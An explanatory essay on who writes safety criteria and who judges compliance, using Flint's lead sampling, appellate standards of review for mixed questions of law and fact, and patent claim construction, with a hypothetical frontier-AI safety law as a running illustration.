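# Who sets AI safety criteria and who judges whether they are met

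## What is divided when one body sets a safety standard and another judges compliance?

A safety standard is a requirement that a product, process or organisation must meet because other people would be harmed if it failed. Legal systems often have one body write the standard and another decide whether a particular product or organisation meets it. In the United States, a federal agency sets the level of lead in tap water at which a utility must act, cities collect the samples, and state officials decide whether the samples put a city over that level. Lawmakers face a similar choice about who should do each job for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Developers of these models have written many of their own safety criteria and checked themselves against them.

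### The chain of decisions

Seven decisions separate the purpose of a safety law from a penalty for breaking it, and a different body can make each one. These bodies may include a regulator, which is a public body with legal power to set or enforce safety requirements, and an evaluator, which is a person or organisation that examines a model or its developer and reports whether it satisfies a requirement. The example in the last column is an invented law against AI models that help people build biological weapons.

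| Step | What it decides | Who might hold it | In the invented law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goal | Which harm to prevent, and how far | Legislature | Nobody should get a biological weapon with a model's help |
| Criterion | The condition that a developer or model must satisfy | Legislature, regulator, standards body, sometimes the developer | A model must not give a beginner "substantial" help |
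| Test method | How to turn the criterion into something measurable: samples, settings, scoring | Regulator, standards body, evaluator, developer | Which laboratory tasks, how many volunteers, safeguards on or off |
| Finding | What is the case | Evaluator or developer; in a lawsuit, a judge or jury | Volunteers with the model finished six steps of ten, those without it four |
| Compliance judgement | Whether those facts satisfy the criterion | Evaluator, regulator, court | Whether two extra steps are "substantial" help |
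| Consequence | What happens next | Regulator or court, within limits that the legislature sets | A delayed release, new safeguards, a fine |
| Review | Whether an earlier decision stands | Senior official, appeal body, court | The developer appeals |

One body may control several steps. A developer that picks its own thresholds, runs its own tests and decides whether to release its model controls every step, including the consequence. The steps also overlap. Whoever chooses the ten laboratory tasks partly decides what "substantial" means, because almost any model will look harmless if the tasks are hard. The compliance judgement is hard to assign because it is what lawyers call a mixed question, which requires both interpreting the law and understanding the facts.

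### Rules and standards

How much power passes to those who judge compliance depends largely on how the criterion is written. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour leaves very little for an officer with a radar gun to decide, whereas a duty to drive "at a reasonable speed" leaves nearly everything to the officer, and then to the judge. Lawyers call the speed limit a rule and the duty a standard, using "standard" more narrowly than in everyday speech.

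In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Kaplow (1992) distinguished rules from standards by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, while a standard gets its content afterwards. In a later encyclopedia entry, *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (2012) placed that later moment in adjudication, when a particular case is decided. He treated timing as separate from detail. A rule can set one speed limit for every road or include fifty pages of exceptions, as long as its content is settled before the driver sets off.

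An open standard therefore transfers lawmaking power to whoever applies it, whether or not anyone intended this. Suppose a statute requires a developer to keep risk "reasonable" and an evaluator certifies that the developer has done so. The evaluator has then defined "reasonable", and the next developer will study the certificate more closely than the statute. This arrangement may be sensible. Kaplow analysed the choice in terms of the cost of information, and a legislature that knows little about a new technology may do better to let someone else work out the details case by case than to set a numerical limit that restricts harmless conduct and permits dangerous conduct.

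Real chains usually contain both forms. The US Safe Drinking Water Act sets a very open standard, requiring the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to prevent anticipated harm to health "to the extent feasible". The agency has to turn that phrase into numbers and deadlines. In a court filing that the Associated Press described in *Trump administration to stand by tough Biden-era mandates to replace lead pipes* (2026), EPA argued that the phrase now leaves it no option but to make utilities replace their lead pipes.

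### Lead in Flint's tap water

The EPA holds that no level of lead in drinking water is safe. Most lead enters the water from the pipe between the main and the house and from the plumbing inside, so two neighbours can have very different readings. A single limit for every tap would make a utility responsible for plumbing it does not own. The federal Lead and Copper Rule of 1991 instead uses a percentile of the readings from a sample of homes.

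The 90th percentile is the result nine-tenths of the way up when the results are ordered from lowest to highest, or roughly the ninetieth result for 100 homes. If it is above 15 parts per billion (ppb), meaning that more than a tenth of the samples are, the city has exceeded the "action level". A home at 16 ppb counts the same as a home at 1,600. An exceedance is not a violation of the law, as City of Flint's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2015) explained to residents. But under the Code of Federal Regulations (1996), a utility over the level had to educate the public about lead, and if it was still over after treating the water, it had to start replacing lead pipes.

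Flint, Michigan, switched its water supply to the Flint River in spring 2014 to save money, and it added no chemicals to stop the river water from corroding the pipes. In the first half of 2015 the city collected 71 samples for the federal lead test. Langkjær-Bain (2017), in *The murky tale of Flint's deceptive water data*, put their 90th percentile at almost 19 ppb, which was above the federal action level. The Michigan Department of Environmental Quality, the state regulator, then told the city to remove two samples, of 104 and 20 ppb. The remaining 69 had a 90th percentile of 12 ppb by Langkjær-Bain's calculation and 11 in the official figures. A one-point gap can arise from the formula alone, because there are several ways to compute a percentile in a small sample. *Beware the Argument*, a post on the blog Theory meets practice, showed that the choice of formula matters for the Flint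 data.

More than a tenth of 71 samples is at least eight, and no more than a tenth of 69 is at most six, so removing two samples above 15 ppb must have taken the city from exactly eight high samples to exactly six, or from 11.3 to 8.7 percent. By a simple count, removing either one alone would have been enough for the city to comply, since seven of 70 samples is exactly a tenth.

The exclusion in Flint was part of applying the test method to two particular samples, and it changed the finding. The criterion stayed at 15 ppb at the 90th percentile. The compliance judgement was then a matter of arithmetic: given 69 results and a 90th percentile of 11 ppb, any official would have concluded that Flint was under the action level.

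The state could cite written rules. Its officials told Michigan Public (2015), a radio station, that the first sample came from a house with a water filter and the second from a business. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Monitoring requirements for lead and copper in tap water* (2007) barred sampling from taps with treatment devices. States may also invalidate a sample from a site that fails the selection criteria, which is one of the grounds listed in New Jersey DEP's *DWSG Sample Rejection for Drinking Water*. That power came from a dispute over the 1991 rule. The American Water Works Association, which represents utilities, had sued, and in settlement talks EPA agreed to propose letting states throw out results in certain circumstances. This seemingly technical change gave state officials control over a decisive step.

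Still, the defence is weak. The rules exclude filtered taps because a filter might make the reading too low, so a reading of 104 ppb from a house with a filter is a reason for more alarm. By excluding that reading, the state used a safeguard against low results to lower its own result. It also enforced the site criteria selectively. The rules call for "worst-case" homes, those with lead pipes, but city officials later admitted that they did not know which homes had them. Barry Nussbaum, a former chief statistician at EPA, told Langkjær-Bain that some of the low readings may also have come from filtered taps or businesses, and no one had looked for those. A task force commissioned by Michigan's governor concluded that the department "misinterpreted" the federal rule and "misapplied its requirements", two kinds of error that courts treat differently.

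Michigan DEQ's *90th Percentile Lead & Copper Calculation*, a 2018 file note, attributes many of the questions about how to validate samples to the way the rule was written, and says the department relied on EPA for guidance. The department may have been defending itself, but it had a point that applies well beyond water. The 1991 rule sets a precise criterion but leaves discretion in the method used to judge whether it is met.

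Flint told residents to run the tap for at least five minutes before letting the water stand for the lead test, a practice that EPA says may lower the reading. The city also handed out narrow-necked bottles that people could fill only from a gentle flow. Marc Edwards, an engineer at Virginia Tech, and LeeAnne Walters, whose house had produced the 104 ppb sample, organised a separate survey. They gave kits to 300 households and got 271 samples back, with a 90th percentile of 26.8 ppb, more than twice the official finding under the same criterion. Their survey was also flawed, because the volunteers were self-selected and the team could not target homes with lead pipes, though the lack of targeting would if anything have lowered the figure. In October 2015 the city went back to its old water supply.

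The federal action level is still the 15 ppb set by the 1991 rule. Michigan has applied a stricter 12 ppb since 2025, according to State of Michigan's *Whitmer, Mayor Sheldon Mark Milestone, Completed Lead Service Line Replacement in Flint* (2026). A rule EPA completed in 2024 lowers the federal level to 10 ppb, and National League of Cities' *Understanding New Lead and Copper Rule Requirements for Local Governments* (2024) gives 1 November 2027 as the date from which utilities must comply. Flint's official 11 ppb would have exceeded that new level even without the two missing samples. EPA also changed the sampling method, and Florida DEP's *Summary of Applicable Schedule Requirements* lists better tap sampling among the new rule's main aims.

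### Auditing a company and evaluating a model

Edwards and his volunteers then measured the water in Flint, but their survey could not explain why the official number was low. Michigan's Auditor General, Doug Ringler, examined how the state's drinking-water office had done its work, though his audit could not show families what was in their water. Michigan Public (2016) reported that the audit criticised the reliance on a single percentile. Officials could have seen a warning in their own data, where samples of 5 ppb or more rose from 17 out of 100 in 2014 to 28 out of 69 in 2015 while the official figure stayed under the limit. The Associated Press (2019) reported that three years after the audit, Ringler's staff found the department was still not fully verifying that utilities had sampled the right homes.

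The same distinction applies to checks on AI developers, though people often blur it. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, found that people use "auditing", "evaluation" and several related words interchangeably. An auditor of a company's procedures uses documents, logs and interviews to check whether the company did what a law or its own policy requires, such as having a risk-management system or running the tests it promised. An evaluator of a model's capabilities gives the model tasks to find out what it can do. A developer that faithfully follows lax procedures can pass the audit with a dangerous model, while a careless developer can have a model too weak to hurt anyone.

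Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes a related distinction between generating facts and analysing evidence in a post on the forum LessWrong. He counts the dangerous-capability tests of METR, a non-profit that studies AI models, as generating facts, and METR's review of a risk report by the developer Anthropic as analysing evidence. He doubts that one organisation should do both, because the skills differ, although METR evidently does. A body that only generates facts stops at the finding in the chain, while analysing evidence takes it towards the compliance judgement, where it matters a good deal whether the criterion has already been fixed. Bogen advises evaluators to define the range of acceptable results before they run a test. An evaluator who sets that range after seeing the score is writing the criterion while judging compliance with it.

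### Who decides, who finds out, who can overturn

Three questions recur wherever a law divides this work. The first is who finally decides what the criterion means. EPA writes the rule for lead, but a court can hold that the agency has misread its own statute. The American Water Works Association is asking a court to rule that EPA did so in the 2024 rule, arguing among other things that the agency has no authority over the stretch of pipe on private land. NRDC's *Groups Head to Court to Defend Lead Pipe Rule* (2026) gave the hearing date as 30 September 2026.

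Another power is finding the facts. In Flint, the city collected the water samples and the state decided which ones counted. The last is the power to overrule either of them. On 26 February 2015, an EPA official told the state regulator by email that some high lead results from Flint still had to be included in the 90th percentile calculation (Flint Water Study, 2015). Despite her email, the state dropped two high samples that summer. The city's next annual water report printed the 2015 results because the law required it to, and noted that not all the sampling sites had met the selection criteria (City of Flint, 2016).

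## How do courts separate what a rule means from whether it was met?

The task force found two kinds of error in Michigan, misinterpreting a rule and misapplying it, and higher courts treat them differently. A higher court will readily correct a judge's misreading of a rule, but if the judge read the rule correctly and then decided the case badly, it will often let the decision stand unless the mistake is glaring. Many disputes fall between the two, because the parties agree on the rule's wording and on what happened but disagree about whether anyone broke the rule.

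### A spill in a supermarket

Suppose a shopper slips on olive oil from a broken bottle, breaks a wrist and sues the supermarket for negligence, which means a failure to take reasonable care. Whether a shop must look for spills or only clean up the ones its staff know about is a question of law, and the answer is the same for every shop. When the bottle broke and when an employee last walked down the aisle are questions of fact. Say the judge, sitting without a jury, finds that the oil lay there for forty minutes on a busy Saturday while two employees stacked shelves nearby. Whether that was a failure of reasonable care is a mixed question, which neither more witnesses nor more reading of the law would settle.

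The standard of review is how closely a court re-examines an earlier decision. In the United States, an appeal court decides questions of law afresh, or "de novo". It accepts a trial judge's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong, even if the appeal judges would have found differently. For facts found by a government agency, the usual test is "substantial evidence", which requires only evidence that a reasonable mind might accept as adequate.

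If the supermarket argues on appeal that it had no duty to inspect, the appeal court decides that question afresh. If it argues that the bottle broke later than the judge thought, it will probably lose. If it argues that forty minutes was reasonable, its chances depend on how the court classifies that mixed question of law and fact.

### Which court is better placed to answer

*Miller v. Fenton* (1985) contains an unusually candid account of how judges classify a question as one of fact or law. A New Jersey man confessed to murder after 58 minutes of questioning by a detective who lied to him about the evidence, and he then fell into what the detective called a "state of shock". The state's highest court held that the confession was voluntary. Federal judges had to presume that a state court's findings of fact were correct, so the case depended on whether voluntariness was a question of fact.

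In *Miller v. Fenton* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court held that whether a confession was voluntary is a legal question, which federal judges had to answer for themselves. Justice O'Connor wrote that the choice to label a question as one of law or fact is sometimes "as much a matter of allocation as it is of analysis". Where Congress has not settled the point, she explained, the choice has at times depended on which court is better placed to decide. A trial judge who has watched a juror answer questions can judge the juror's bias better than an appeal judge reading a transcript. But police take confessions in private, and whether their methods are compatible with a fair system of justice does not depend mainly on a witness's demeanour. State courts were still better placed to decide the underlying facts, such as whether the police had used the tactics the suspect described. Since Congress narrowed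 federal review of state convictions in 1996, federal judges must generally accept a state court's reasonable answers even on law, but the Supreme Court still cites *Miller* on which court is better placed to decide.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *U. S. Bank N. A. v. Village at Lakeridge, LLC* (2018) turned that idea into a working test. Lakeridge, a bankrupt company, owed U.S. Bank over $10 million and its own parent company $2.76 million. It needed one creditor to accept its reorganisation plan, and the consent of an "insider" such as the parent did not count. A member of the parent's board then sold the $2.76 million claim for $5,000 to Robert Rabkin, with whom she had a romantic relationship, and Rabkin accepted the plan. Whether he too was an insider depended on whether the sale was "at arm's length", meaning conducted as though the two were strangers. The bankruptcy judge thought it was,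 because Rabkin had looked into the investment and the couple lived apart and managed their money separately.

Justice Kagan, writing for a unanimous court, explained that how much an appeal court should defer depends on the kind of work the mixed question requires. It should usually decide afresh if the answer involves "developing auxiliary legal principles of use in other cases", in the opinion's words as quoted by the law firm Patterson Belknap. It should usually defer if the answer depends on weighing the details of one case. The U.S. Supreme Court thought applying the arm's-length test took "precious little" legal work, since judges had long used the phrase without elaborating on it. The bankruptcy judge's answer therefore stood unless it was clearly wrong. An appeal court would probably treat the forty minutes in the supermarket the same way, because spills differ so much that a ruling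 on one is little help in deciding the next.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by three colleagues, pointed out that the Court had accepted the arm's-length test without asking whether it was the right test for an insider. A different test, she said, might have involved more legal work and so called for closer review. Whoever writes the criterion can therefore affect who makes the final decision on compliance, perhaps without noticing.

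In *Bufkin v. Collins*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2025) applied the *Lakeridge* test to veterans' benefits. The Department of Veterans Affairs must give a veteran the benefit of the doubt when the evidence for and against a claim is in "approximate balance". The Court divided this decision into two steps. Officials first weigh each piece of evidence, which is plainly fact-finding, and then decide whether the evidence as a whole balances, which is "at most a mixed question" of law and fact. The Court held that the second step was also mainly factual and that courts should overturn it only for clear error. The veterans had compared the decision to a ruling on whether police had probable cause, which appeal courts review afresh, but the majority was not persuaded. SCOTUSblog's *Bufkin v. Collins* records a seven-to-two vote, with Justices Jackson and Gorsuch dissenting.

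### One statute, two labels

The government may let some people stay in the United States if their removal would cause "exceptional and extremely unusual hardship" to a close relative. Immigration law bars courts from reviewing these decisions, except for constitutional claims and "questions of law". In *Wilkinson v. Garland* (2024), the Supreme Court held that whether settled facts amount to that level of hardship is a mixed question of law and fact that counts as a question of law under the exception. Courts can therefore review the answer, but only deferentially, because the question is mostly factual.

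Two years later the Court had to classify a similar question under another clause of the same statute. This clause makes an agency's "findings of fact" conclusive unless any reasonable decision-maker would have to disagree. Douglas Urias-Orellana had fled El Salvador with his wife and child after a hitman shot two of his half-brothers and vowed to kill the whole family. The family moved several times within the country, but men who wanted money kept threatening him. An immigration judge believed his account but refused asylum. Under the local appeal court's precedents, death threats count as past persecution only if they are "so menacing as to cause significant actual suffering or harm", and he had provided no medical or psychological evidence of this.

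No one disputed what had happened to him. The Regulatory Review's *Expanded Deference, Diminished Review, Relief Restricted* (2026) explains that the appeal courts disagreed about whether the judge's conclusion was like a finding of fact or was a mixed question whose legal part they should review afresh. The Supreme Court counted five appeal courts that deferred to the whole conclusion and six that reviewed the legal part afresh, though all six had sometimes deferred to the whole conclusion too.

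In *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously chose deference, and the family lost. Justice Jackson, who had dissented in *Bufkin*, wrote the opinion. She accepted that a decision about persecution involves more than facts, but held that the clause on findings of fact covers all of it. Her main reason was that the Court had deferred in this way in 1992 and Congress had written that approach into the statute in 1996. *Wilkinson* did not prevent this result, because it concerned whether courts could review a decision at all, not how closely.

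Applying a legal standard to agreed facts can therefore count as a "question of law" under one clause of a statute and receive the deference due to "findings of fact" under another. The ruling also shows the limits of *Miller* and *Lakeridge*. When the legislature has left the matter open, judges ask who is better placed to decide, but a legislature can settle it with one sentence in a statute.

### Britain and Canada

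In Britain, many tribunal decisions can be appealed only on a point of law, so whether a question is classed as law or fact can decide whether there is an appeal at all. In *Edwards v Bairstow* (1955), two men had bought a spinning plant and resold it at a profit. Tax commissioners decided that this was not a trading venture, which spared the men income tax on the profit. The House of Lords, then the highest court, reversed the decision because the facts allowed only one reasonable conclusion and the commissioners had reached the opposite one. A tribunal's answer therefore stands unless it falls outside the range of reasonable answers, which is an error of law.

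The UK Supreme Court went further in *Jones v First-tier Tribunal* (2013). A man deliberately stepped into traffic and caused a crash that severely injured a lorry driver, who sought compensation as the victim of a "crime of violence". The tribunal refused, the Court of Appeal overruled it, and the Supreme Court restored the refusal. Lord Hope called for a pragmatic approach to the line between law and fact, so that specialist tribunals could use their expertise. Lord Carnwath agreed that the division depends partly on who is competent to decide.

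In Canada's leading case, *Housen v Nikolaisen* (2002), a passenger was badly hurt when a truck missed a bend on a rural road, and the trial judge found the municipality partly liable in negligence for not putting up a warning sign. The Supreme Court of Canada held that appeal courts should decide questions of law afresh but overturn findings of fact only for "palpable and overriding error". The same deference applies to mixed questions of law and fact unless the appeal court can isolate a legal mistake, such as the use of the wrong test. The court restored the trial judge's ruling by five votes to four. The majority thought she had asked how an ordinary careful driver would have handled the bend, while the dissenters thought she had not, which would have been a legal mistake.

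US judges sort mixed questions by whether answering them takes mainly legal or factual work, whereas Canadian judges start from deference to the trial judge and look for a legal error they can separate out. *Housen* suggests that the Canadian approach is no easier, since the nine judges split five to four over whether the trial judge's reasons contained such an error.

### Do law and fact differ in kind?

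In *The Myth of the Law-Fact Distinction*, first published in 2003, Pardo and Allen (2017) argue that it is a mistake to look for a true dividing line, because law and fact do not differ in what they are, in how people come to know them, or in any way that analysis can reveal. For example, it is a fact about the world that a legislature passed a statute in certain words, and a lawyer works out what the statute requires from documents and inference, much as an investigator reconstructs a crash. On their account, the labels "law" and "fact" reflect a practical choice about who should decide. That choice depends on the relationship between judge and jury (still contested in patent cases), on how people conventionally use the two words, and on whether a matter has general importance or belongs to one particular event. The last consideration is very close to the *Lakeridge* test.

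*Law and Fact in Administration* (Proctor, 2026) uses an example from the US tax authority's guidance. Donna Lee sells cars six days a week in a dealer's showroom, a manager checks her valuations, and she earns commission. The guidance concludes that she is an employee. That conclusion is a statement of law about an imaginary person, but the same sentence would be the decision in the case if a real Donna Lee went to court.

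Proctor concedes that the labels are conventions but still defends a firm line, with "law" ending where the lawmaker's work ends. Suppose a statute uses the word "adjacent" and the best available definition is "near". That definition doesn't settle whether a point five miles from a forty-mile railway is adjacent, so whoever answers must use their own judgement. Proctor classes that judgement as fact because, in her view, calling it "law" would give lawmaking power to someone who was only supposed to apply the law. She notes that the legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis would call such questions law, and that they would be policy under Jeffrey Pojanowski's approach. This disagreement is roughly what Pardo and Allen would predict.

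Other critics object that the practical account explains too little. *What about the non-legal facts* (2019) argues that asking whether a judge or a jury is better placed to decide does not add to our understanding. It takes up a suggestion in Pardo and Allen's article that the real contrast is between legal and non-legal facts. *Questions of Fact in the Practice of Law*, a reply to a companion article, accepts Pardo and Allen's critique only up to a point. The critics are right about the clear cases. A legislature can change what shops must do about spills but not how long the oil lay on the floor. However, that contrast does not settle whether forty minutes was too long, and on such mixed questions Pardo and Allen are more persuasive.

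### What a factual label protects

Once a court treats an answer as factual, the answer can stand even if it is wrong. In *Lakeridge*, the bankruptcy judge's ruling survived although one appeal judge thought he had clearly erred. Justice Kennedy also saw room for doubt, because no one had offered the $2.76 million claim to other buyers, who might have paid more than $5,000. After *Urias-Orellana*, two immigration judges could hear the same story, reach opposite conclusions about persecution and both be upheld, if each conclusion was reasonable.

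Deference also gives little guidance for the next case, because the appeal court says only that the answer was reasonable. In *Lakeridge*, Justice Kagan thought this loss was small because another ruling on arm's-length sales would not have clarified much. The loss is likely to be larger when a criterion is new and nobody has yet worked out what it requires.

A party can still challenge what the criterion means. Urias-Orellana's lawyers argued that the threats against him met the "so menacing" test, but they never challenged the test itself. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that they hadn't, and the government agreed that courts would review a purely legal challenge to the test afresh. A losing party therefore has good reason to present its complaint as a dispute about what the test means.

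The same would be true under the hypothetical law against AI models that give beginners "substantial" help with biological weapons. Suppose an evaluator decides that help completing two extra laboratory steps out of ten is substantial, and the statute makes this finding binding unless it is unreasonable. A developer would probably lose if it argued that two steps are not many. It would do better to argue that "substantial" means enough help to finish a weapon, because a court could decide what the word means without deferring to the evaluator, unless the statute left that to a regulator. The court's interpretation would also bind the evaluator in later cases.

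## How does patent law split the work between judges, juries and technical bodies?

In an American patent trial, a judge first interprets the criterion by deciding what the disputed words of the patent cover. A jury then decides whether the defendant's product falls within them. Courts have worked this way since the 1990s. A great deal of money often depends on the meaning of a single word, and researchers have counted how often judges' readings survive an appeal.

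### What a patent claims

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. Its specification describes the invention in enough detail for a person skilled in the field to make it, and its claims define what the owner's rights cover. The applicant writes both, and an examiner at the patent office accepts or rejects them.

In *Markman et al. v. Westview Instruments, Inc., et al* (1996), the Supreme Court used a textbook's example of a patent claim to a ceiling fan with three blades attached to a solid rod connected to a motor. Anyone who sells that fan without permission infringes the patent, even if they add a pull cord. Someone who replaces the solid rod with a hollow one may also infringe, because patent law covers some trivial changes that fall outside the wording of a claim.

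In patent law, the claim is the criterion. Claim construction is the decision on what the claim's words mean, and the verdict on infringement is the compliance judgement, although a product that meets this criterion infringes the patent.

### One word in a dry-cleaning patent

Markman owned a patent on a system for tracking clothes through a dry-cleaning shop with a keyboard, a processor and bar-coded tickets. His claim covered a system that could "maintain an inventory total". Westview sold a system that also printed bar codes, but it tracked invoices and charges, not clothes. A jury heard a witness for Markman explain the claim and found infringement. The trial judge overrode the verdict, reasoning that an "inventory" had to include the actual clothes.

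The Supreme Court unanimously held that the meaning of "inventory" was a matter for the judge alone. The US Constitution preserves the right to a civil jury roughly as it stood in 1791, but patents had no claims then, so history gave no clear answer. Justice Souter looked to precedent and then, citing *Miller v. Fenton*, asked who would do the job better. He favored judges because, unlike jurors, they interpret documents all the time. Markman objected that experts have to testify about technical terms, and that juries are good at deciding which witness to believe. Souter doubted that a witness's credibility would often decide the question. A definition has to fit the whole patent, so even an honest and confident expert can offer a wrong one, and only a close reading of the document will reveal the error.

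Souter treated uniformity as an independent reason. If a jury in Philadelphia decided that "inventory" includes cash and Markman then sued a second company in Texas, the verdict could not bind that company, because it took no part in the first trial, and a new jury could define the word the other way. A third company designing its own product would not know which definition to follow. A judge's ruling on a question of law carries weight as precedent, and a single appeal court, the Federal Circuit, hears patent appeals from the whole country. Souter claimed only that this would promote certainty, not guarantee it. Of his reasons, uniformity applies best to safety rules, because two evaluators who read "substantial" differently would in effect hold rival developers to different laws.

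### "Only if"

Trial judges now usually settle the meaning of disputed claims at a separate "Markman hearing", but a judge can still leave the question to the jury by accident. O2 Micro owned patents on circuits that power the lamps behind laptop screens. Its claims covered a circuit in which a feedback signal controls the power "only if" the signal is above a set threshold. BiTEK, which made rival controllers, pointed out that the signal in its products still controlled the power below the threshold while the lamp was lighting up and, in one model, for 32 microseconds after the signal dropped. O2 Micro replied that "only if" applied only once the lamp was running steadily.

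In *O2 Micro International Limited v. Beyond Innovation Technology Co., Ltd* (2008), the Federal Circuit threw out a jury's finding of infringement because the trial judge had left a dispute about the patent's scope to the jury. The parties disagreed about whether the phrase "only if" allowed an exception. The trial judge recognized this but ruled that the phrase needed no construction because it has a well-understood meaning, so the jury heard expert witnesses and the inventor testify about its scope. The Federal Circuit explained that the parties agreed on what the words meant but not on how broadly they applied in this patent, and that the court, not the jury, must resolve a real dispute about scope.

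*The Interpretation-Construction Distinction in Patent Law* distinguishes the linguistic meaning of a claim from its legal effect, and uses the term "construction zone" for this kind of gap, where the words leave the effect open. Linguistics cannot close the gap. The jury, for example, could not have used a dictionary to decide whether a lamp's first moments counted. Whoever closes the gap is therefore making a policy choice.

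The Federal Circuit added that judges need not construe every term, since the parties may agree on a claim's scope and disagree only about whether the product fits. The two kinds of dispute are hard to tell apart. Whether "only if" allows a lapse at start-up sounds like a question about scope, and whether a circuit that lapses at start-up satisfies "only if" sounds like one about the product, but the same evidence answers both. Li and Quigley noted in *O2 Micro Issues at the Federal Circuit a Decade Later* that the court was still issuing opinions on when a judge must construe a term and when the dispute belongs to the jury.

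The sequence also means that errors can take years to correct. The trial judge made his mistake in August 2005, and the appeal court corrected it in April 2008, after a full trial based on that mistake.

### Obviousness

Defendants in patent cases often argue that the patent is invalid as well as denying that they infringed it. One common ground is that the invention would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field, which makes it unpatentable. In *Graham v. John Deere* (1966), the Supreme Court made obviousness a question of law that rests on findings of fact, including what earlier inventions contained, how the new one differs from them and how much skill people in the field had.

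In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), Teleflex had a patent on an adjustable car pedal combined with an electronic sensor, and its expert swore that the combination was not obvious. The Supreme Court ruled against Teleflex without sending the case to a jury. Nobody seriously disputed what the earlier pedals and sensors did, and an expert's opinion alone could not stop a judge from deciding whether the combination was obvious.

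A patent trial can raise two questions that each mix law and fact. Courts treat whether a product falls within a claim as a question of fact for the jury, but whether an invention was obvious as a question of law for the judge. Judges often let juries vote on obviousness too, then review that conclusion afresh. It is hard to find anything in the questions that explains the difference, which fits Pardo and Allen's view that the labels "law" and "fact" reflect a choice about who should decide.

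### Three averages and one range

Teva sold Copaxone, a drug for multiple sclerosis. Teva's patent covered a way of making the active ingredient, a mixture of molecular chains of different sizes, with "a molecular weight of about 5 to 9 kilodaltons" (a unit of mass for large molecules). When Teva sued Sandoz and other companies that wanted to sell generic versions, they argued that the claim was too unclear to be valid because a mixture has no single molecular weight. Chemists can average the weights of its molecules in at least three ways, and the patent did not say which to use.

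In a hypothetical sample of ten chains, six weigh 4 kDa, three weigh 12 kDa and one weighs 20 kDa, for a total of 80 kDa.

| Average | Calculation | Result | Against a range of 5 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak: the most common weight | Six of the ten chains weigh 4 | 4 kDa | Below |
| Number average: total weight divided by the number of chains | 80 ÷ 10 | 8 kDa | Inside |
| Weight average: each chain counts in proportion to its weight | (6 × 4² + 3 × 12² + 1 × 20²) ÷ 80 | 11.6 kDa | Above |

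A company making this mixture would infringe the claim under one average but not under the other two. The criterion gives precise numbers but omits part of the test method. The choice of average therefore decides the case, whereas the choice of percentile formula in Flint may have moved the official figure by one point.

In *Teva Pharmaceuticals USA, Inc. et al. v. Sandoz, Inc. et al* (2015), the Supreme Court used a less extreme sample, with four molecules of 6 kDa, three of 8 and three of 9. The peak is 6 and the number average is 7.5. The Court put the weight average at more than 8, though the standard formula gives about 7.7. All of these figures fall between 5 and 9, so the sample shows that the averages differ but not why the difference would lead to a lawsuit.

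The trial judge heard experts from both sides and decided that a chemist reading the patent would take "molecular weight" to mean the peak. A chemist can read the peak directly from the chart that the patent's measuring technique produces, whereas the other averages need further calculation. Sandoz pointed to a graph in the patent that seemed to contradict this. The legend listed one sample's molecular weight as 7.7, but that sample's curve peaked at about 6.8. Teva's expert testified that converting the data into a curve shifts the peak slightly, and Sandoz's expert disagreed. The judge believed Teva's expert. The Federal Circuit, which at that time reviewed every part of a claim construction afresh, did not accept the explanation and held the claim invalid.

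### Who has the last word on a technical term

The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that the Federal Circuit had used the wrong standard to review the finding about the shifting peak. When a trial judge relies only on the patent's own documents (the claims, the specification and the record of what the applicant told the examiner), the judge is deciding a question of law, and an appeal court reviews the answer afresh. If the judge also needs outside evidence, such as expert testimony on how chemists used a term at the time, the findings on that evidence stand unless they are clearly wrong. The judge must then decide what the term means in this particular patent, and the appeal court reviews that conclusion afresh even if the facts point strongly one way.

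Justice Breyer argued on practical grounds that a trial judge who has sat through the whole case and can question the experts learns more of the science than appeal judges can. Sandoz warned that separating fact from law is often difficult, and Breyer answered that appeal courts have long managed it. Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Alito, dissented, arguing that claim construction involves no "findings of fact" in the relevant sense.

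The later ruling suggests that Sandoz's warning had some force. The Supreme Court sent the case back, and in *Teva Pharmaceuticals USA v. Sandoz Inc* (2015) the Federal Circuit accepted the trial judge's factual findings, including the one about the shifting peak, but again held the claim invalid, by two votes to one. By then the Supreme Court had also tightened the test for clarity, requiring that skilled readers be able to determine a claim's scope with "reasonable certainty".

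The main problem was what the applicants had told the patent office. In two later applications with nearly the same specification, examiners had rejected "average molecular weight" as unclear because it did not specify which average. The applicants replied in the first that kilodaltons imply the weight average, and in the second that a skilled reader would take the term to mean the peak average. The office accepted both replies. The first was scientifically wrong, since chemists use kilodaltons for all three averages, and the trial judge had found that a skilled reader would not have relied on it. Judge Moore, writing for the majority, accepted that the reply was wrong but held that its effect on the claim was a question of law. The majority held the applicants to the reply because they had used it to get a patent.

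Judge Mayer, dissenting, thought the majority had overridden a finding of fact by relabelling it as law. Whether an obvious mistake would mislead a chemist looks like a question about chemists, and Mayer noted that courts treat what earlier patents teach as fact when they decide obviousness. Moore's answer was that fairness requires letting competitors hold an applicant to its public statements, and chemists can't settle what is fair. Both positions are reasonable, so it mattered who had the power to choose the label. Teva lost the patent claim even though it had won in the Supreme Court on the standard of review.

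The examiners spotted the defect years before any of these judges did. They had the technical knowledge to see that a range was incomplete if it didn't name the average used, but they twice accepted an explanation from the applicant, and nobody reconciled the two explanations.

### How often appeal courts disagree

For years the Federal Circuit overturned so many claim constructions that trial judges complained openly. *Informal Deference* (Anderson and Menell, 2013) puts the peak reversal rate above 40 percent. In *Phillips v. AWH* (2005), the court tried to make its method more consistent by telling judges to rely mainly on the patent's text and history and to give dictionaries less weight.

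Anderson and Menell counted appeals from 2000 to 2011 and found that the Federal Circuit reversed the trial judge's reading of a little under 40 percent of disputed terms before *Phillips* and about a quarter afterwards. Early studies had suggested that *Phillips* changed little. Anderson and Menell attribute the drop to informal deference, meaning that the court's judges had begun to give weight to the trial judge's view while the court still claimed to review everything afresh. Some of the judges admitted this, and in *Teva* the Supreme Court quoted one who described giving "proper informal deference" to trial judges.

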